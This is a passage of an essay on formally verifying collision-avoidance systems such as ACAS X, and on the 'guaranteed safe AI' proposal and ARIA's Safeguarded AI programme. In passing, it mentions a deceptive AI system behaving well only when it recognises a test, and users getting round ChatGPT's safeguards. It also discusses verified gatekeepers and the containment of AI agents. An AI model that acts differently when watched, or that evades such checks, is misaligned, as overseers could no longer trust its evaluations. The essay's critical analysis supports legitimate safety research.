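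With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, about 15 billion of these points, or 2.3%, were counterexamples, where the table's advice could lead to a near collision although a better advisory was available. The other 97.7% include points where no advisory is provably safe, so 97.7% is not the share of points with safe advice.

In one counterexample, the other aircraft is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the pilot's own aircraft climbs at the same rate. Without advice, they would swap altitudes and pass about 1,000 feet apart 22 seconds later. The pilot follows the table's advice not to climb and levels off, and the two aircraft pass within 67 feet of each other. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to an inaccurate estimate of the time until the aircraft meet. The development team began improving that estimate and also received the other counterexamples for use in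 stress tests.

Many counterexamples would not end in a near collision, because the model assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, while the real system would often correct it. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), a longer version of the work, also covers a second advisory. But both sets of proofs assume that the other aircraft flies straight. If its pilot turns or climbs, perhaps on the advice of another collision avoidance system, the first premise is false.

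A model of another pilot that is simple enough for a proof may leave things out, but it can still support a safety guarantee if what the pilot actually does is among the behaviours it allows. It does not have to predict which one the pilot will choose. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft may choose any vertical acceleration up to a limit. It proves conditions under which the pilot using ACAS X always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near collision. The limit is essential, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more manoeuvrable aircraft. It is also much easier to justify than a forecast of the other pilot's intentions, since it follows from the type of aircraft. However, proving that a safe manoeuvre exists does not show that the ACAS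 X table recommends it.

### A better score and more collisions

The costs in the table stand in for what people want, which is few near collisions and few needless alerts. To test the costs, von Essen and Giannakopoulou kept them the same and rebuilt the table on finer grids. They expected fewer near collisions, but the probability of one rose significantly, while the number of alerts fell. Each new table was still better as measured by the costs, because its expected total cost was lower.

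The reason is the ratio of the penalty for a near collision to the penalty for an alert. If that ratio is 100, the best table withholds every alert that lowers the probability of a near collision by less than one percentage point. A finer grid identifies such alerts more accurately. The designers had chosen the penalties by intuition, and a coarser optimization had hidden their implications.

This supports the general objection that the more powerful the optimization, the more it exploits any gap between a formal requirement and the intention behind it. For ACAS X there is a good reply, because engineers can separately measure each outcome they care about. von Essen and Giannakopoulou set a target for each outcome and search for costs that meet all the targets. The search either finds a suitable table or proves that none exists. A finer table found this way reduced the simulated near-collision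 probability from about 2.5 to 2.1 in 10,000, with about as many alerts as before.

A requirement can also be too narrow. A descent that avoids the other aircraft by 200 feet satisfies the formula of Jeannin and colleagues even if it flies the aircraft into a hillside. The real system adjusts its advice near the ground, but the proofs leave these adjustments out. The AMLAS guidance describes a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Engineers proved that regions with the same advice contain no inconsistent alerts, but a network could pass this check and still give consistently bad advice. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* therefore includes the motion of the aircraft in the verification and checks whether the network's advice can lead to a near collision. The paper covers two simplified open-source systems,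 and its result holds only if the aircraft stay within the assumed limits on their motion.

### What the sensors miss

Jeannin and colleagues assume that ACAS X knows the positions and speeds of both aircraft exactly. Measurement errors can matter a great deal, as the room example shows. If the thermometer always reads 0.3 degrees too high and the heater uses the rule that cancels the measured deviation, the room settles around 0.3 degrees below its setpoint. Its risk of leaving the safe range within 100 steps then rises from 0.007% to about 2.3%.

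A proof can allow for a sensor error with a known limit or distribution, as the filters with state estimates do. Learned perception is harder to account for, because nobody can write down a formula for which camera images show a pedestrian. A safety margin around a pedestrian's estimated position can cover an error of a few centimetres, but it does not help if the detector misses the pedestrian entirely.

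In the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) recommend stating the requirement for the whole vehicle. A safe distance from people can be defined without defining what a person looks like to a camera. The proof still depends on how often the detector fails, and they suggest combining different sensors. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. If a tenth of each detector's misses have a common cause, such as fog, the rate is at least one in 10,000. This approach therefore replaces an assumption about perception with one about independence, which engineers can test if they have a lot of data.

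### From formulas to a running machine

Computers round numbers, and this can make a sound method unsound. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a program that stores a safety probability of 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁸ in this format rounds it to exactly 1 and loses the small probability of failure. The program can avoid this by storing the probability of failure instead and always rounding it up. Rounding in the controller usually matters less. An error of a millionth of a degree in the heater's input barely changes the room's probability of failure, and a small margin in the proof can cover it.

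A more serious gap opens if the proof covers a simpler version of the controller than the one in use. Jeannin and colleagues checked the ACAS X table only at its grid points, while the system interpolates between them. Suppose three advisories have these costs at two neighbouring grid points:

| Advisory | First point | Second point | Halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Descend | 10 | 0 | 5 |
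| No advisory | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The system advises climbing at the first point and descending at the second, but gives no advisory halfway between them. Checking only the two grid points would miss this. Jeannin and colleagues propose checking whole cells instead. If all corners of a cell have the same advisory, that advisory applies throughout the cell. The other cells need closer analysis.

Even a complete proof about the software holds only if the hardware works. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the physical hardware. They propose extending the proofs to processors, memory and sensors, and adding a mechanism that reveals tampering. The extended proofs would still depend on assumptions, but on ones that physics can support.

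### Pilots who respond too late

Under the probabilistic model of the early ACAS X, the near-collision probability from the worst starting state is 6.9 in 10,000. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou find that this probability drops to 2.3 in 100 million if the pilot always reacts at once. A correct proof that assumes the pilot always reacts at once could therefore understate the risk by a factor of 30,000.

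The model includes slow pilots, but their habits may change, for instance if frequent alerts teach them to wait. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example from road traffic, where people may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them. So no proof made before deployment can establish the fifth premise.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitors and backup controllers like those in the previous section. They also suggest giving the guarantee a time limit, after which the system has to shut down or enter a safe mode unless its developers verify it again. This works for a factory robot that can stop, but not for an aircraft 20 seconds from a collision.

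### The proposal to extend the pattern to advanced AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of safety-critical AI to provide guarantees of the same kind. They call this family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI". It has three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world,
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects,
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

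In controller synthesis, these correspond to the dynamics, the requirement and the proof method. The AI system may remain a black box, because the verifier has to approve its outputs before they take effect.

Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Testing also relies on the assumption that operation will resemble the test conditions, and a deceptive system might recognize a test and behave well only during it. They compare this to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but with a better theory of structures, the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade.

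The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of priorities for AI safety research, also concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about frontier systems, the most capable AI models. The weakness of testing is a good reason to look for better methods, but it does not show that proofs can provide that assurance.

### Whether anyone can model the world

Critics doubt that a useful world model is possible for an AI system that talks to millions of people or influences an economy. Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies.

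First, the model can include its own uncertainty. As with learned dynamics, a limit on the probability of a model error at each step still gives a guarantee, but with a lower probability. This is correct, but a 99% guarantee over 10,000 steps requires a limit of about one in a million per step, even if the requirement certainly holds in the model.

Their second reply is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too. This inference seems too quick. A planner only needs to predict the effects of one plan, and it can choose a plan whose effects are predictable. A verifier has to rule out harm from every output it approves, including harm that nobody planned. The planner's knowledge may also exist only inside a neural network, in a form that people cannot inspect.

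The third reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the most convincing of the three because outsiders can challenge an explicit assumption, as Cleaveland and colleagues did with the straight-flying aircraft. However, it only supports writing models down and gives no reason to expect them to be good enough for a guarantee.

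Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of people can be both accurate and understandable, so they propose allowing for a set of possible behaviours, as the game models of aircraft do. Physical limits keep this set manageable for a robot, but a chatbot has no comparable limit. If the model allows people to do anything with an answer, almost no useful answer is provably harmless. If it excludes some uses, the guarantee depends on nobody attempting them.

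### Whether anyone can define harm

People also disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the word is vague and that substitutes for it tend to fail under strong optimization, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. The finer ACAS X tables are a small example of this. They also accept that learning the specification from human preferences has serious problems, because the data usually fit many different sets of preferences.

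They reply that other approaches need to define their goals too, and that future AI could help by finding cases where two proposed definitions disagree. They also recommend starting with tasks that avoid the problem, such as making a DNA synthesizer provably unable to produce certain listed pathogens. This requirement is precise because it does not mention harm, but it covers only the listed pathogens, so it would not stop a dangerous sequence that nobody has thought of. A more general screening system would need a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Even perfect knowledge of physical laws would not be enough to build that model without facts about human cells.

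The objections are therefore strongest against guarantees for general-purpose systems and much weaker against guarantees for single tasks.

### The distance in scale

One of the proposal's examples is an AI system that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatment. The table compares it with ACAS X.

| | ACAS X | Medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Motion of two aircraft | Human body and its environment |
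| Requirement | Stay 500 feet apart horizontally or 100 feet vertically | Correct diagnosis and effective treatment |
| Outputs | 16 advisories, or none | Any medical advice |
| Time span | Under a minute | Course of an illness |

The controllers in the earlier benchmarks are closer to the left column, and most of their models have fewer than ten variables. Even for ACAS X, Cleaveland and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the implementation directly, because its core table leads to at least half a trillion cases.

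But the number of cases is not a fundamental barrier. Jeannin and colleagues' formulas cover infinitely many encounters and reduce the check at each grid point to simple arithmetic. As with neural certificates, an untrusted AI system can search for proofs while a small, trusted program checks them. In *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis from May 2026, Ammann expects this to change how proof effort grows with the size of a system. She cites a test in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line software toolkit, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. Writing software is different from proving it correct, but this kind of progress makes it unwise to treat today's proof sizes as a limit.

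Making proofs easier to produce would help most with the fourth premise and the verifier. It would help less with the world model and the specification, where the difficulty is knowing what to prove. Ammann herself expects that, as verification grows, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

### ARIA's change of direction

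The largest test of the proposal covered here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple started the programme, which has run since mid-2024. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could control systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

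The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says the programme cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for modelling and verification.

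The second change concerned applications. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA dropped a planned funding call for systems that combine software with physical processes and made cybersecurity the main focus. The original plan had assumed that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, an assumption ARIA considers refuted. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Dalrymple remains a technical adviser, and the existing projects on physical systems continue to their planned end.

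ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware already in use. Their targets range from systems for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, is an encouraging precedent. Its formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter.

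The new focus avoids some of the hardest premises. A program's behaviour follows from the rules of its programming language, so the world model can be far simpler than a model of society, and engineers can define many security requirements exactly. Success would therefore be only limited evidence for the original proposal. A proof that AI-written software lacks a given kind of security flaw does not show that the AI that wrote it will act safely elsewhere.

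The programme ends in late 2027. ARIA still lists energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials among the possible later applications, and Ammann leaves open whether progress will justify another funding call for applications in 2027.
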